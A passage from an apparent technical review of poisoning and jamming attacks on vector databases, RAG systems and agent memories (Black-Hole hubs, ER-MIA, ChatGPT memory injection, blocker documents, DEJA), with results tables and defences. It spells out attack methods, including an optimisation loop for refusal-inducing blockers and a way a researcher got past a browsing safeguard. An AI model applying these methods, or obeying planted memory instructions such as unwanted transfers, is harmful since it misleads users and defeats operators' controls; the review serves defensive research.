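When the planted vectors made up 1% of the database and all sat at its overall centre, they took only about 30% of the top-ten places. A real collection covers many topics, and the average of cookery, tax law and football may not be close to any of them. The overall centre also became less likely to be nearer than any stored vector as collections grew from 100 to 100,000 documents. But with clusters of about 100 vectors, the chance that a cluster's own centre was nearest stayed above 84% by distance and 74% by cosine at every collection size.

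For the main experiment, Li and colleagues therefore divided each database into more than 3,000 clusters using k-means, a standard method that groups vectors around shared averages. They put the planted vectors close to each cluster's average, again at 1% of the database. They tested three embedding models on HotpotQA, Natural Questions (real Google queries answered from Wikipedia) and MS MARCO (web search), with up to 3,000 queries per run. The ranges for MO@10 cover four types of index, one exact and three approximate.

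| Collection | MO@10, Contriever | MO@10, BGE | MO@10, GTE | Searches with at least one planted result (exact index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 75–81% | 68–78% | 65–72% | 90–94% |
| Natural Questions | 52–55% | 58–59% | 46–49% | 70–80% |
| MS MARCO | 55–58% | 30–31% | 31–32% | 46–72% |

The type of index made little difference because the attack exploits where the vectors are, not how they are searched. Planted vectors came close to filling 80% of the top ten results only on HotpotQA, although the paper's text gives roughly that figure across datasets and models. Its headline figure of 94.4% of queries "successfully attacked" counts every search that returned at least one planted result, even if the other nine were genuine.

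The vectors' positions mattered much more than their number. When the researchers estimated each cluster's centre from a single sampled vector, MO@10 stayed below 2%. Even 1% of a large database is still many vectors, though, and for the 9 million passages in MS MARCO it is 90,000. With a tenth as many vectors, MO@10 for Contriever fell to 41% on HotpotQA, 17% on Natural Questions and 15% on MS MARCO.

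An agent's store may hold only a few hundred entries. In a store of 500, 1% is five vectors, which can take at most half of the ten places in a search's results. But a single overall centre works best in a small collection, so ten vectors placed there, or 2% of the store, might be enough to fill all ten. Li and colleagues measured how close the centre is in collections of about this size, but not how many retrieved places planted vectors would take.

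They did measure the effect on answers, using LongRAG, a question-answering system that retrieves from long documents. Its F1 score fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA, from 44.5 to 33.3 on 2WikiMQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue. All three datasets require several steps of reasoning. The model may have learned some of these answers in training, which could explain part of the remaining accuracy. Training would not help it with private facts, such as which night a particular office runs its backup.

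### Attacking with less access

In the main experiment, the attacker had a copy of every stored vector. When the attacker had only 10% of them, MO@10 for Contriever was 62% on HotpotQA, 26% on Natural Questions and 19% on MS MARCO.

In another variant, the attacker does not need a copy of the database but must still know the embedding model and be able to insert vectors. The attacker collects surrogate questions from public datasets, embeds them with the same model, clusters them and inserts vectors at the cluster centres. This can work because questions tend to have similar forms, so their embeddings occupy similar regions even when their subjects differ. Across 14 public datasets, this surrogate attack exceeded 30% MO@10 on ten and reached 98.3% on one, a dataset of climate change claims. On six, it outperformed the attack that used the database's own vectors, presumably because it targeted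 the questions instead of the documents. It also reached 81.5% on a collection of 138 million documents, where the surrogate questions did not overlap with the test questions.

The four datasets on which the attack failed were SCIDOCS, Quora, TREC-COVID and ArguAna. In each, the queries and the stored texts had very similar embeddings, so genuine entries already occupied the region the attacker was targeting. Quora, for example, matches questions with other questions. An agent that stores whole conversations and searches them with new messages may be more like Quora than an encyclopedia. If so, the surrogate attack would be weaker against it, but this is a guess.

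An attacker can also work without access to the victim. Some public datasets come with precomputed embeddings, so the attacker can download one, add vectors, upload the altered version and wait for somebody to import it. MO@10 was 71% to 76% on three such datasets.

Adding genuine vectors to the store later can weaken the attack. When the researchers added vectors from other datasets, equal to half the original collection, MO@10 fell to 33% on HotpotQA but fell by only 1% on MS MARCO. Deleting genuine vectors slightly strengthened the attack, so agents that evict old entries may become more vulnerable.

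### Two kinds of defence and what they cost

One defense is to transform the embeddings so that hubs become less common. Li and colleagues tried three existing methods for this on Contriever embeddings, and a detector that removes suspicious vectors. Recall, in the last column, measures how well the search still finds the results it should.

| Defence | MO@10, HotpotQA | MO@10, MS MARCO | MO@10, Natural Questions | Recall in the top ten |
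|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 55% | 53% | – |
| Z-score normalisation | 83% | 65% | 69% | 86–90% |
| Centred L2 normalisation | 2% | 12% | 10% | 59–77% |
| noHub | 1% | 14% | 47% | 5–11% |
| Detector | 7% | 2% | 2% | 95–96% |

With Z-score normalisation, the planted vectors took up more places in the search results than they did without any defence. Centred L2 normalisation, which subtracts the average vector from every embedding and rescales the result to length 1, stopped most of the attack but made ordinary searches much worse. noHub made ordinary searches almost useless, which is the kind of harm an availability attack aims to cause.

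The detector looks much better in the table. It samples 0.1% of the vectors in each cluster, uses each one as a query, and counts how often the searches return each stored vector. It then removes any vector whose count is more than twice the median for vectors returned at least once. With an approximate index, this takes seconds.

But the table covers the attack built from the database's own vectors. Against the surrogate attack, the detector reduced MO@10 only from 93% to 92% on HotpotQA, from 81% to 68% on Natural Questions and from 39% to 17% on MS MARCO. The detector takes its test searches from stored documents, but the surrogate vectors lie near users' questions, so the test searches never return many of them. An obvious improvement would be to search with a sample of past questions, which an agent already has if it logs its searches.

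Re-embedding every text with a new model completely removes the planted vectors' advantage. Li and colleagues consider this too expensive to do often, because re-embedding 138 million documents took more than ten hours on eight H200 processors, or would cost about $166 through OpenAI's cheaper embedding service. At that price, re-embedding an agent's 10,000 notes would cost about one cent. In the basic form of the attack, the attacker chooses the vectors first and attaches text afterwards, so a planted vector will usually differ from the embedding of its own text. Re-embedding the text with the current model and comparing the result with the stored vector should therefore expose the attack. None of the defences that Li and colleagues tested makes this comparison.

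### Whether an agent's user could do this

The Black-Hole Attack, as tested, requires the attacker to insert vectors directly, whereas an ordinary user of an agent supplies only text. The attack therefore threatens systems that import ready-made embeddings, let plugins or customers write vectors to a shared database, or leave the database open to an intruder who can append records. A system that computes every embedding from stored text is exposed only if the attacker can find text whose embedding falls where most searches will return it.

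Images make this easier because an attacker can alter their pixels slightly. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) used 100 captions to alter one image so that it ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions. The strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. They name denial of service as one possible use, but a single hub takes only one place in the search results. The share of relevant images that ranked first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, while the share in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. One hub would therefore have little effect on an agent that reads ten results, and an attacker would need about ten.

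The image attack also depended on knowing the embedding model or a closely related one. Altered images that the researchers made with related models ranked first for about 77% of captions, but for only about 0.1% on a model with a different architecture. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026), three of five agent memory systems that store images retrieved planted images at least 87.5% of the time, though each image targeted particular questions instead of most searches.

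Text is harder to adjust because an attacker can only swap whole words or fragments. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) reported success rates above 50% on several embedding models with up to 500 planted passages. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) got less than 6% with the same method when they planted 100 passages among 8.8 million and asked varied questions. In a separate test on single queries, they traced the method's weakness mainly to sequences of word fragments that changed when written out as text. An agent that paraphrases the text would change the wording much more.

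The GASLITE method appends about 100 word fragments to the attacker's message, using the embedding model's internal weights to move the passage towards the average of a set of sample questions. On a single topic, this came close to what an ideally placed vector could achieve. With ten passages, at least one reached the top ten results for more than half of new questions on six of nine models. On varied questions, at least one of 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of searches on most models, and a single passage achieved nothing. Text can therefore reach the centre of a topic, but GASLITE has not shown that a few texts can reach the top results for most searches. Its 100 passages were about 0.001% of the collection, far below the 1% in the Black-Hole experiments, so these results don't establish what a larger number could do.

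Testing each new entry before storing it can catch most texts optimised to appear in many searches. The gate in *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) compares each new document with 5,571 sample queries and holds it back if it would enter the top ten results for more than about four of them. It caught 91% of optimised text hubs on average and wrongly held back about 1% of ordinary documents. It also held back 86% of natural hubs, the 1% of genuine documents that searches return most often. In an agent's memory, these might be the entries the agent relies on most.

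An attacker can get past this gate by writing entries that each target a single question. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, planted ten fluent texts per target question, each combining the question's own terms with a false claim. The texts passed the gate and took all ten places in the search results, and the model, Qwen2.5-7B, repeated the claim for 88% of the targets. Writing such texts requires no access to the embedding model. But covering 300 unrelated kinds of question this way would take about 3,000 entries, which would amount to a targeted flood.

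Screening for odd language removes many genuine documents, even when the planted text is not perfectly fluent. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) planted 40 documents to cover one topic in a collection of about 2 million, then tested a filter that removes text a language model rates as improbable. When the filter was strict enough to remove half of the planted documents, it also removed about 512,000 genuine ones. Searches for most of the topic's questions still returned planted documents from the remaining 20.

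None of these studies used ordinary conversation to plant a text in an agent's memory that most unrelated searches then returned. *MemoryGraft* (2025) comes closest in the share of retrieved records that were planted. Planted records were a small minority of a MetaGPT data-analysis agent's memory but made up 23 of the 48 records it retrieved. The test was small and does not show that the records would be retrieved for unrelated work. The planted entry in *InjecMEM* is instead designed to be retrieved only when users raise a chosen topic, so that the agent behaves normally on other topics.

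## False and meaningless entries that lower accuracy

An attacker who knows what an agent has stored can plant an altered copy of a useful entry. The copy will usually rank highly whenever the original does, so the attacker doesn't need a text that ranks highly for most questions. Piehl and colleagues built their attack framework, ER-MIA, on this idea. The entries they plant include false statements, instructions not to answer, and gibberish.

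### Altered copies and false answers

In ER-MIA's content-based setting, the attacker has seen past conversations but doesn't know what anyone will ask later. Once the system has stored its genuine entries, the attacker alters the content of each one and feeds the result in through ordinary conversation. An altered entry *m*′ must stay close to some genuine entry *m*, so that

$$\cos(\phi(m), \phi(m')) \ge \sigma$$

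for a threshold σ between 0 and 1. A copy that is close to the entry is usually close to the question too. Suppose the backup entry scores 0.80 against a question, and the altered copy has a cosine of 0.95 with the entry. If the alteration moves the embedding in a direction unrelated to the question, which is likely with hundreds of dimensions, the copy scores about 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. It ranks just below the original. In the earlier example with two places, it would push out the entry about Dana's key, and the agent would read the backup entry next to its altered copy.

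In the question-targeted setting, the attacker needs no past conversations but has to predict the questions. For each question, the attacker plants one or two entries that restate it and give a false answer.

The altered copies are of three kinds. The first is instructions that tell the model to ignore a subject or deny any knowledge of it, and the paper also includes plain statements that nothing is known. The second is contradictions, which deny the original fact or replace it with an incompatible one. A language model writes the first two kinds, keeping as much of the original wording as it can. The third is meaningless text, which a simple program makes by shuffling an entry's words or changing some of its letters.

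The content-based attack needs a lot of planted text. Each type of attack adds one planted entry for every genuine one, so if the system saves them all, planted text makes up half of the store, or two-thirds when two types are combined. Piehl and colleagues say their attacks need few entries relative to the size of the store, but that fits only the question-targeted setting, where planted entries made up roughly 10%. The main Black-Hole experiments planted 1%.

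### Losses on a conversation test

In the LoCoMo test, a system stores a long conversation that runs over many sessions and then answers questions about it. Piehl and colleagues used ten conversations and four kinds of question. Single-hop questions need one fact, multi-hop questions need several, temporal questions ask about times and dates, and open-domain questions also draw on general knowledge.

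They attacked two memory systems, Mem0 and A-Mem, each retrieving ten entries per question. Mem0 extracts short facts from the conversation and compares each with similar stored facts before changing its store. A-Mem saves each item as a note with keywords, tags and a description, links it to related notes, and can revise the descriptions of older notes. Most runs used Llama 3.2 3B, a very small open model. The table shows how far F1 fell, averaged equally across the four kinds of question.

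| Planted entry | Fall in F1, Mem0 | Fall in F1, A-Mem |
|---|---|---|
| States that nothing is known about the subject (general negation) | 73% | 14% |
| Directs the model, in absolute terms, to deny any knowledge (harsh instruction) | 71% | 27% |
| Directs the model not to answer on the subject | 68% | 10% |
| Directs the model, more mildly, to deny any knowledge | 65% | 23% |
| Contradicts the fact | 50% | 10% |
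| Negates the fact | 49% | 6% |
| Changes letters (noise) | 44% | 9% |
| Shuffles the words | 38% | 6% |

The percentages in the A-Mem column may be slightly too high. Most of them imply a clean multi-hop score of 21.5, but the paper reports 19.5. Using 19.5, the losses would range from 4% to 25%.

Of the single types of entry, instructions did the most damage on both systems, largely by making the model deny or decline, which the next section covers. Combining types did more damage, though Piehl and colleagues report combinations only for Llama 3.2 on Mem0. The most damaging pair was a general negation and a direction not to answer, which reduced overall F1 by 88%, from 23.6 to 2.9. (Overall F1 counts every question equally, so it differs a little from the average in the table.) Adding a harsh instruction as a third entry didn't lower the score any further.

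They repeated three of the single attacks on two larger open models.

| Memory system and planted entry | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-oss 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, contradiction | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Mem0, general negation | 73% | 74% | 72% |
| Mem0, harsh instruction | 71% | 67% | 69% |
| A-Mem, contradiction | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| A-Mem, general negation | 14% | 10% | 4% |
| A-Mem, harsh instruction | 27% | 22% | 5% |

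The attack barely affected GPT-oss on A-Mem, but using a larger model made hardly any difference on Mem0. A better model can choose between a true entry and a false one only if it receives both, so the results in the table suggest that Mem0 often failed to give the model the true entry.

A-Mem's advantage mostly disappeared in the question-targeted setting. One false answer per question cut average F1 by 40% to 48% on A-Mem and by 44% to 52% on Mem0, depending on the model. Two false answers cut it by 47% to 62% on A-Mem and by 53% to 57% on Mem0. Piehl and colleagues' adaptation of PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on document collections, cut F1 by only 4% to 13%.

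### Low scores before the attack

Even without an attack, average F1 with Llama 3.2 was only about 21 out of 100 on either memory system. The best of the six combinations of model and memory system, GPT-oss with A-Mem, reached 31. F1 penalises correct but wordy replies, so these scores can understate how many answers were correct. But few answers matched the reference exactly. With Llama 3.2 on Mem0, 12% did for single-hop questions and between 2% and 4% for each of the other question types.

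With scores this low, a small percentage fall may mean very little. Shuffled words lowered A-Mem's score by 6%, or about one point of F1. Scores on temporal questions rose slightly, from 25.4 to 26.2, with shuffled words and with noise. A-Mem also ran at a temperature of 0.5, which makes a model's replies vary from one run to the next.

Other figures suggest that this variation was large. With GPT-oss on A-Mem, contradictions lowered F1 on 44% of the questions counted, yet the average fell by only 2%, so many other scores must have risen. The paper reports only one clean run, so readers can't tell how much the scores change by chance. Chance could easily explain the smallest losses on A-Mem, but the losses of 38% or more on Mem0 are much too large for that.

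F1 can also go up when answers get worse. With Llama 3.2 on A-Mem, F1 on open-domain questions rose from 9.0 to 12.1 when the attacker planted one false answer per question, and to 14.1 with two. Piehl and colleagues warn that a wrong answer can share topic words with the right one, which probably explains the rise. The real damage from false answers may therefore be somewhat greater than the fall in F1.

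### Retrieving more entries doesn't help

A larger *k* gives the useful entry a better chance of being retrieved when the memory is flooded with independent texts. Piehl and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 entries on Mem0 with Llama 3.2. The table gives overall F1.

| Store | *k* = 10 | *k* = 20 | *k* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 23.60 | 26.14 | 25.57 |
| One false answer per question | 11.99 | 11.14 | 10.20 |
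| Contradictions | 11.31 | 11.15 | 10.40 |
| Harsh instructions | 6.56 | 5.85 | 6.16 |
| General negations | 5.79 | 5.55 | 5.20 |

Going from 10 to 20 entries improved the clean store by about 2.5 points. The attacked stores got worse, but by less than two points even at 30 entries.

The altered copies could do damage by taking retrieval places from genuine entries or by misleading the model, and these figures help to separate the two effects. With one altered copy for every genuine entry, the 20 places at *k* = 20 hold roughly ten genuine entries. If lost places were the whole problem, the attacked store at *k* = 20 should do about as well as the clean store at *k* = 10, which scored 23.60. The attacked store scored 11.15 with contradictions and 5.55 with general negations, so most of the loss must have another cause. Either the planted text misled the model, or the genuine entries were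 no longer there to retrieve.

Piehl and colleagues attribute the declines to the growing chance that a search returns a planted entry. But at *k* = 10, at least 98% of searches already returned one in all four attacks, so that chance had almost no room to grow. For the three content-based attacks, this rate is also weak evidence about similarity, because ten entries drawn at random from a store that is half planted would include a planted one 99.9% of the time. The rate is more informative for the false answers. If they make up 10% of the store, a random draw of ten would include one about 65% of the time, whereas the actual searches did so 98.6% of the time. Malicious occupancy would have been a better measure for all four attacks.

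### How gibberish does damage

The most surprising result in ER-MIA is that shuffled words and noise lower accuracy even though they assert nothing false and give the model no instructions. On Mem0, shuffled words cut average F1 by 38% and noise cut it by 44%. With both in the store, overall F1 fell from 23.6 to 10.3. An attacker can produce them with a few lines of code and without understanding the conversation. They would also be hard to catch with a contradiction check, which a later section covers.

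The loss of places in the retrieved results is again a poor explanation. A garbled copy normally ranks below its original, so a question that needs one fact should still get it, while a question that needs several facts should suffer more. On Mem0, the questions that need one fact suffered more.

| Planted text | Fall in F1, single-hop | Fall in F1, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | 51% | 22% |
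| Noise | 53% | 34% |

Mem0 may have damaged its own entries. A model that treats a garbled sentence as a correction might overwrite a good entry with a bad one or delete it, which would leave nothing in memory to answer a single-hop question. Alternatively, a context full of broken sentences may have made the small model more likely to answer wrongly. Piehl and colleagues don't report how many genuine entries survived, and they didn't try noise or shuffling on the two larger models, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

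An obvious missing control is a run with accurate paraphrases. If adding one correct restatement of every entry also lowered F1 on Mem0, the cause would be the extra volume or the way the system handles near-duplicates, not the garbling. A run with unrelated text would also help. *D-MEM* (Song and Xin, 2026) describes a suitable test, a version of LoCoMo in which small talk, passing status updates and stray remarks make up 75% of the turns.

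Text unrelated to the questions seems to do much less harm. In one configuration that *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) tested on LoCoMo, adding 400 irrelevant sessions lowered the share of questions answered correctly within a set budget by only 1.42 points, although that share was already low. Similarly, in Ding and colleagues' travel-planning experiments, unrelated entries did less damage than repeated history.

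*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) directly compared the effects of meaningless text and false details, though not as an attack. Its agent has a text memory that a model rewrites overnight, and the researchers corrupted some of the conversation the model used for the rewrite. At 40% corruption, random text lowered recall only slightly, while altered details lowered it by 17 percentage points. The model often flagged the random text unprompted. After nine nights of a run that used text from *Moby-Dick*, the memory held 112 notes marking content as corrupted and none of the novel's text. In a run with altered details, it held one such note.

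The difference was clearest for answers that appeared in several places. When the researchers corrupted some of those places and left at least one intact, the agent answered 79% of the questions correctly with random text but only 40% with altered details. (The two groups contained different questions, 57 and 67 of them. With no corruption the figure was 75%.)

This makes ER-MIA's result on Mem0 look less general. However, sentences from a novel are easier to recognise as out of place than a scrambled copy of a genuine entry, which shares the entry's names and most of its words. The overnight rewrite also lets the model clean up the memory, whereas the small model in ER-MIA had to judge each new item as it arrived.

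### Why Mem0 lost more than A-Mem

In an appendix, Piehl and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Mem0 keeps its entries in a fairly flat list, where planted entries compete with genuine ones on equal terms, and its update step can change or delete genuine entries. A-Mem's structured notes and links may dilute the influence of any one planted entry. The researchers consider these factors likely contributors but don't test them separately. The two systems also used different embedding models and temperatures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory design.

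The update step is the explanation that fits the results best. If genuine entries were missing from Mem0, that would explain why neither a larger model nor retrieving more entries helped, and why single-hop questions suffered badly. A-Mem never deletes a note, as Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*. They planted false passages aimed at 47 factual questions, with Qwen3-4B managing the memory and the larger Gemma 4 31B answering. Planted text reached the answering model for every question with A-Mem and for 70% of the questions with Mem0. With A-Mem, the model still answered 66% correctly, so A-Mem seems to preserve the true entries without keeping the false ones out.

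The argument from structure is weaker. *MemPoison* (2026) compared three kinds of store and found that flat chunks of text were the most vulnerable, which supports the first reason. But stores of extracted facts, like Mem0's, were comparatively robust, and notes arranged in a hierarchy only partly weakened the attack. *MemPoison* measured how often planted entries moved the agent towards the attacker's chosen answer, so a store could do well on its test and still lose useful entries.

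A-Mem was the weaker of the two systems against a single planted instruction. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) added one instruction to a tool's output and tracked it through later tasks. The test used GPT-5.6-Luna, a much stronger model than any in ER-MIA.

| Measure | A-Mem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which some form of the instruction entered memory | 99% | 61% |
| Later tasks for which the agent retrieved it | 90% | 57% |
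| Later tasks in which the agent carried it out | 21% | 8% |

After *MemoryDojo* tuned the wording to each memory system, the agent carried out the instruction more often with A-Mem than with Mem0 on all four models tested. Mem0's extraction step probably discards some planted text before it is stored. However, *MemoryDojo* set up Mem0 to extract new facts and add them to the store, so the test gives little evidence about the updating and deleting that may have hurt Mem0 in ER-MIA.

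These results are compatible. A-Mem saves nearly everything, which helps an attacker who wants one instruction to persist but also keeps the evidence a good model needs to answer correctly. Mem0 is more selective, and an attacker may be able to exploit that to make it discard useful entries. ER-MIA does not show that A-Mem is safer in general.

### Tests on stronger systems

There is good evidence from outside ER-MIA that the question-targeted attack works. Karunanidhi tested a different memory system and measured a 55-point fall in accuracy from false statements that made up only 1.2% of the stored text. A model had written these statements in a single pass, without tuning them to the retrieval system. The test's high starting score of 85% also removes the main doubt about ER-MIA's figures.

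No published work appears to repeat the content-based attack on a stronger model or another memory system. The closest test is again part of *MemoryDojo*. Yang and colleagues first loaded each memory with a history of harmless conversations, averaging about 48 sessions and 500 messages. They then planted one instruction during a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and finished with a question about the old history. Accuracy on that question fell with A-Mem, Mem0 and Graphiti (which stores facts as a graph) but didn't change significantly with Letta or Memora.

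The planted instructions were to do things like send an unwanted email or make a bank transfer. They were unrelated to the history, so the lost recall was a side effect. The agents' success on ordinary tasks was largely unaffected. This is some evidence that planted text can make a memory worse at unrelated questions even with a recent model, but one instruction is a far smaller attack than one altered copy per entry.

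The harmless history also protected the memory somewhat. It reduced the share of later tasks for which agents retrieved the planted instruction from 70% to 38% with A-Mem and from 38% to 19% with Mem0. ER-MIA's content-based attack avoids this dilution by planting as many entries as there are genuine ones, but the attacker then has to see what the agent stores and keep writing as the store grows.

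## Entries that make the agent refuse or give empty answers

The most damaging single entries in ER-MIA made the model decline to answer or deny any knowledge, but the attacker planted one for every genuine entry. Just one entry can be enough if the model receives it in every conversation. In 2024 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, planted a memory in ChatGPT that made it answer every later message with a maintenance notice.

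### A maintenance notice in every chat

Memory was a new ChatGPT feature at the time, and OpenAI had turned it on by default. ChatGPT called a tool to save short facts about the user, and the software added the whole list to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before each chat. A planted memory therefore didn't have to match the user's question for the software to load it.

In *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, published on Embrace The Red, Rehberger made ChatGPT save false memories by placing instructions in a Google document or an uploaded image. One attempt could add dozens. Instructions on a web page failed at first, apparently because OpenAI had added a safeguard for browsing, but Rehberger got around it a few times, for example with a page that asked for an image and a new memory together. A simple injected instruction could also delete all existing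 memories.

Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* then turned this into a denial of service. The planted memory presented a maintenance notice as the user's preferred reply. ChatGPT gave that notice in every later chat until the user deleted the entry from the list of memories or turned memory off. The only warning was a small "Memory updated" label that appeared at the moment of the attack. This was a single demonstration with no count of failed attempts, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked.

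According to Rehberger, OpenAI closed the earlier report about planted memories as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not consider it a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed, because a stranger's text could add or delete memories that affected every later chat. Rehberger recommends that ChatGPT not call tools automatically once untrusted text has entered a chat, ask before deleting all memories, and limit how many it can save at once.

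In April 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could draw on past chats as well as its list of saved memories, so deleting a saved memory may no longer remove every trace of planted text. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that outside content could still make ChatGPT save false memories, and could do the same to Claude and Gemini. Instructing the models to guard against this helped inconsistently. The study planted false facts about users, so it doesn't show whether a planted maintenance notice would still stop ChatGPT from answering.

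### One document that blocks one question

When an agent searches its memory, a planted text has to be retrieved before it can stop an answer. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed that one document can both get retrieved and block the answer, and called the attack jamming. Their example is a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries. A refusal suits this attacker better than a false answer because it contains nothing to fact-check and models often decline to answer anyway.

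The attacker can add one document to a RAG collection, edit it repeatedly, ask questions and read the replies. The attacker knows the exact question to block, but not which embedding model or language model the system uses or how many documents it retrieves.

One of the two parts of the planted "blocker" document repeats the question, so its embedding is close to the question's and the document gets retrieved. The system retrieved more than 97% of blockers for their own questions and none for any other question in the test.

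The rest of the document has to bring about the refusal. Shafran and colleagues tried a direct order to ignore the other documents, a text written by GPT-4 Turbo, and a text found by trial and error. The trial-and-error method works as follows:

1. The attacker starts with 50 tokens, all exclamation marks, and picks a refusal to aim for. It may cite a lack of information, a risk of harm or a risk of misleading the user.
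2. A program picks one of the 50 positions at random and makes 32 variants, each with a different token there.
3. It puts each variant into the collection in turn, asks the question and records the reply.
4. It keeps whichever version produced the reply closest to the chosen refusal, and returns to step 2.

If *A*<sub>b</sub> is the reply to version *b*, *R* the chosen refusal and *Ê* an embedding model that the attacker picks, step 4 keeps

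$$b^* = \arg\max_b \ \text{sim}\big(\hat{E}(A_b),\ \hat{E}(R)\big)$$

The search took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 queries to the target system for each question blocked. For the smaller models, this took about 20 minutes on two processors. The finished text is gibberish and contains no instruction.

The tests used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS MARCO and retrieved five documents per question. A question counted as blocked if the system answered it before the attack, rightly or wrongly, but not afterwards. The ranges cover two embedding models and the three kinds of refusal.

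| Model | Blocked, Natural Questions | Blocked, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 60–72% | 58–65% |
| Llama-2 13B | 52–60% | 51–57% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59–73% | 44–54% |
| Vicuna 7B | 44–51% | 41–54% |
| Vicuna 13B | 34–50% | 31–44% |
| Mistral 7B | 32–45% | 28–44% |

A direct order to claim a lack of information often blocked more questions than the optimised text, and it took no search to produce. On Natural Questions with the Contriever embedding model, the order blocked 73% to 87% of questions, the optimised text 34% to 67%, and the texts that GPT-4 Turbo wrote 20% to 53%. But an order works only on models that follow instructions found in documents, and developers now train models not to do this.

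Blockers optimised on one model rarely worked on another. They blocked at most 19% of questions when the researchers moved them among the six models in the table, and at most 13% on eight larger or proprietary models. Optimising directly against the target model blocked three of ten questions on GPT-4o mini, one of ten on GPT-4o and three of ten on Gemini 1.5 Flash. All of these models are now old, and such small samples are weak evidence about current ones.

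Llama-2 7B, the easiest model to jam, also ranked highest for overall trustworthiness on the DecodingTrust benchmark. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the attack exploits a model's training to avoid unsafe answers. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only three models, and one was a different version from the one they attacked.

Several defences were tested on Natural Questions with the GTR-base embedding model. StruQ and SecAlign, in the table, train a model to ignore instructions in documents.

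| Defence | Blocked without it | Blocked with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | 32–72% | 2–16% |
| Rewording the planted document | 32–72% | under 10% |
| Retrieving ten documents instead of three, Llama-2 7B | 60% | 51% |
| Retrieving ten documents instead of three, Vicuna 7B | 72% | 26% |
| StruQ | 25–60% | 25–80% |
| SecAlign | 25–60% | 5–20% |

StruQ mostly made the optimised attack stronger, although it weakened direct orders on two of the three models tested. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, easily distinguished the blockers from genuine documents, averaging 291 for blockers and 16 for genuine documents. Even without an attack, rewording made 5% to 14% of questions lose their answer, depending on the model, though 6% to 10% gained one.

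Shafran and colleagues consider it unrealistic to reword every document in a collection, but agents that summarise text before saving it effectively do this already. An attacker would also rarely be able to edit one entry thousands of times. ER-MIA's results on Mem0 suggest that a refusal written in plain language is much more likely to work.

A single blocker could in principle block questions on a whole topic. Shafran and colleagues describe concurrent work by Chaudhari and others in which one document matches any question containing a chosen word and contains an instruction for the model to say that it doesn't know. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of both models. Shafran and colleagues leave open whether a single document can block a whole class of questions without that knowledge.

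### Fluent replies that say nothing

Users notice refusals, and operators can count them. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) designed the Deceptive Evolutionary Jamming Attack (DEJA) to cause soft failures instead, in which the reply sounds careful but never gives a definite answer.

In one example, a user asks where a film takes place, and before the attack the system correctly names a lake. After the attack, it lists that lake and two others, says that archives disagree and advises the user to consult several sources. The claim of disagreement comes from the planted document, which attributes it to an invented standards body. A test that checks whether the reply contains the right name would mark this answer correct.

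A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the usefulness of each reply from 1 to 5. It considered whether the reply resolved the question, how specific its facts were and how much of it was padding. This Answer Utility Score divides replies as follows:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4.0–5.0 | Answers the question |
| 3.6–3.9 | Relevant, but leaves out important details |
| 2.0–3.5 | Soft failure |
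| 1.0–1.9 | Refuses or reports too little information |

The planted document contains the question, a passage that gets the document retrieved and leads into the deception, and a passage that gives the model a reason to hedge. The reason may be that sources conflict, the matter is one of opinion, rules restrict the answer, hidden factors complicate it, the records are incomplete, or the answer depends on the user's circumstances. Another language model picks the reason that best suits the question and writes several candidate passages.

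The attack then improves the candidates over up to ten rounds by revising and combining them. If a candidate leads to a reply with score *u*, its fitness is

$$F = \frac{1}{D + 0.01}, \qquad D = \begin{cases} 1.5\,|u - 3| & \text{if } u > 3.5 \\ |u - 3| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A good answer with a score of 5 gives its candidate a fitness of 0.33, and a flat refusal with a score of 1 gives 0.50. The film reply scored 2.8, for a fitness of 4.76. The search therefore moves away from both refusals and useful answers. The search took three to five rounds on average, with five to ten candidates in each, so it needed a few dozen trials, while jamming needed thousands.

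Zhang and colleagues started with 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FiQA, a set of questions about finance, and dropped those the clean system answered badly. During the attack, they let the system retrieve one extra document so that the planted one displaced nothing and any loss came from its content. The results in the table use GTR-base embeddings and compare DEJA with a simpler planted text that only tells the model to hedge.

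| Questions and model | DEJA: soft failures | DEJA: refusals | Order to hedge: soft failures | Order to hedge: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama-2 7B | 92% | 1% | 42% | 30% |
| Natural Questions, Mistral 7B | 82% | 0% | 71% | 3% |
| FiQA, Llama-2 7B | 98% | 0% | 68% | 23% |
| FiQA, Mistral 7B | 94% | 0% | 89% | 2% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-2 7B | 80% | 14% | 16% | 79% |
| HotpotQA, Mistral 7B | 82% | 4% | 73% | 26% |

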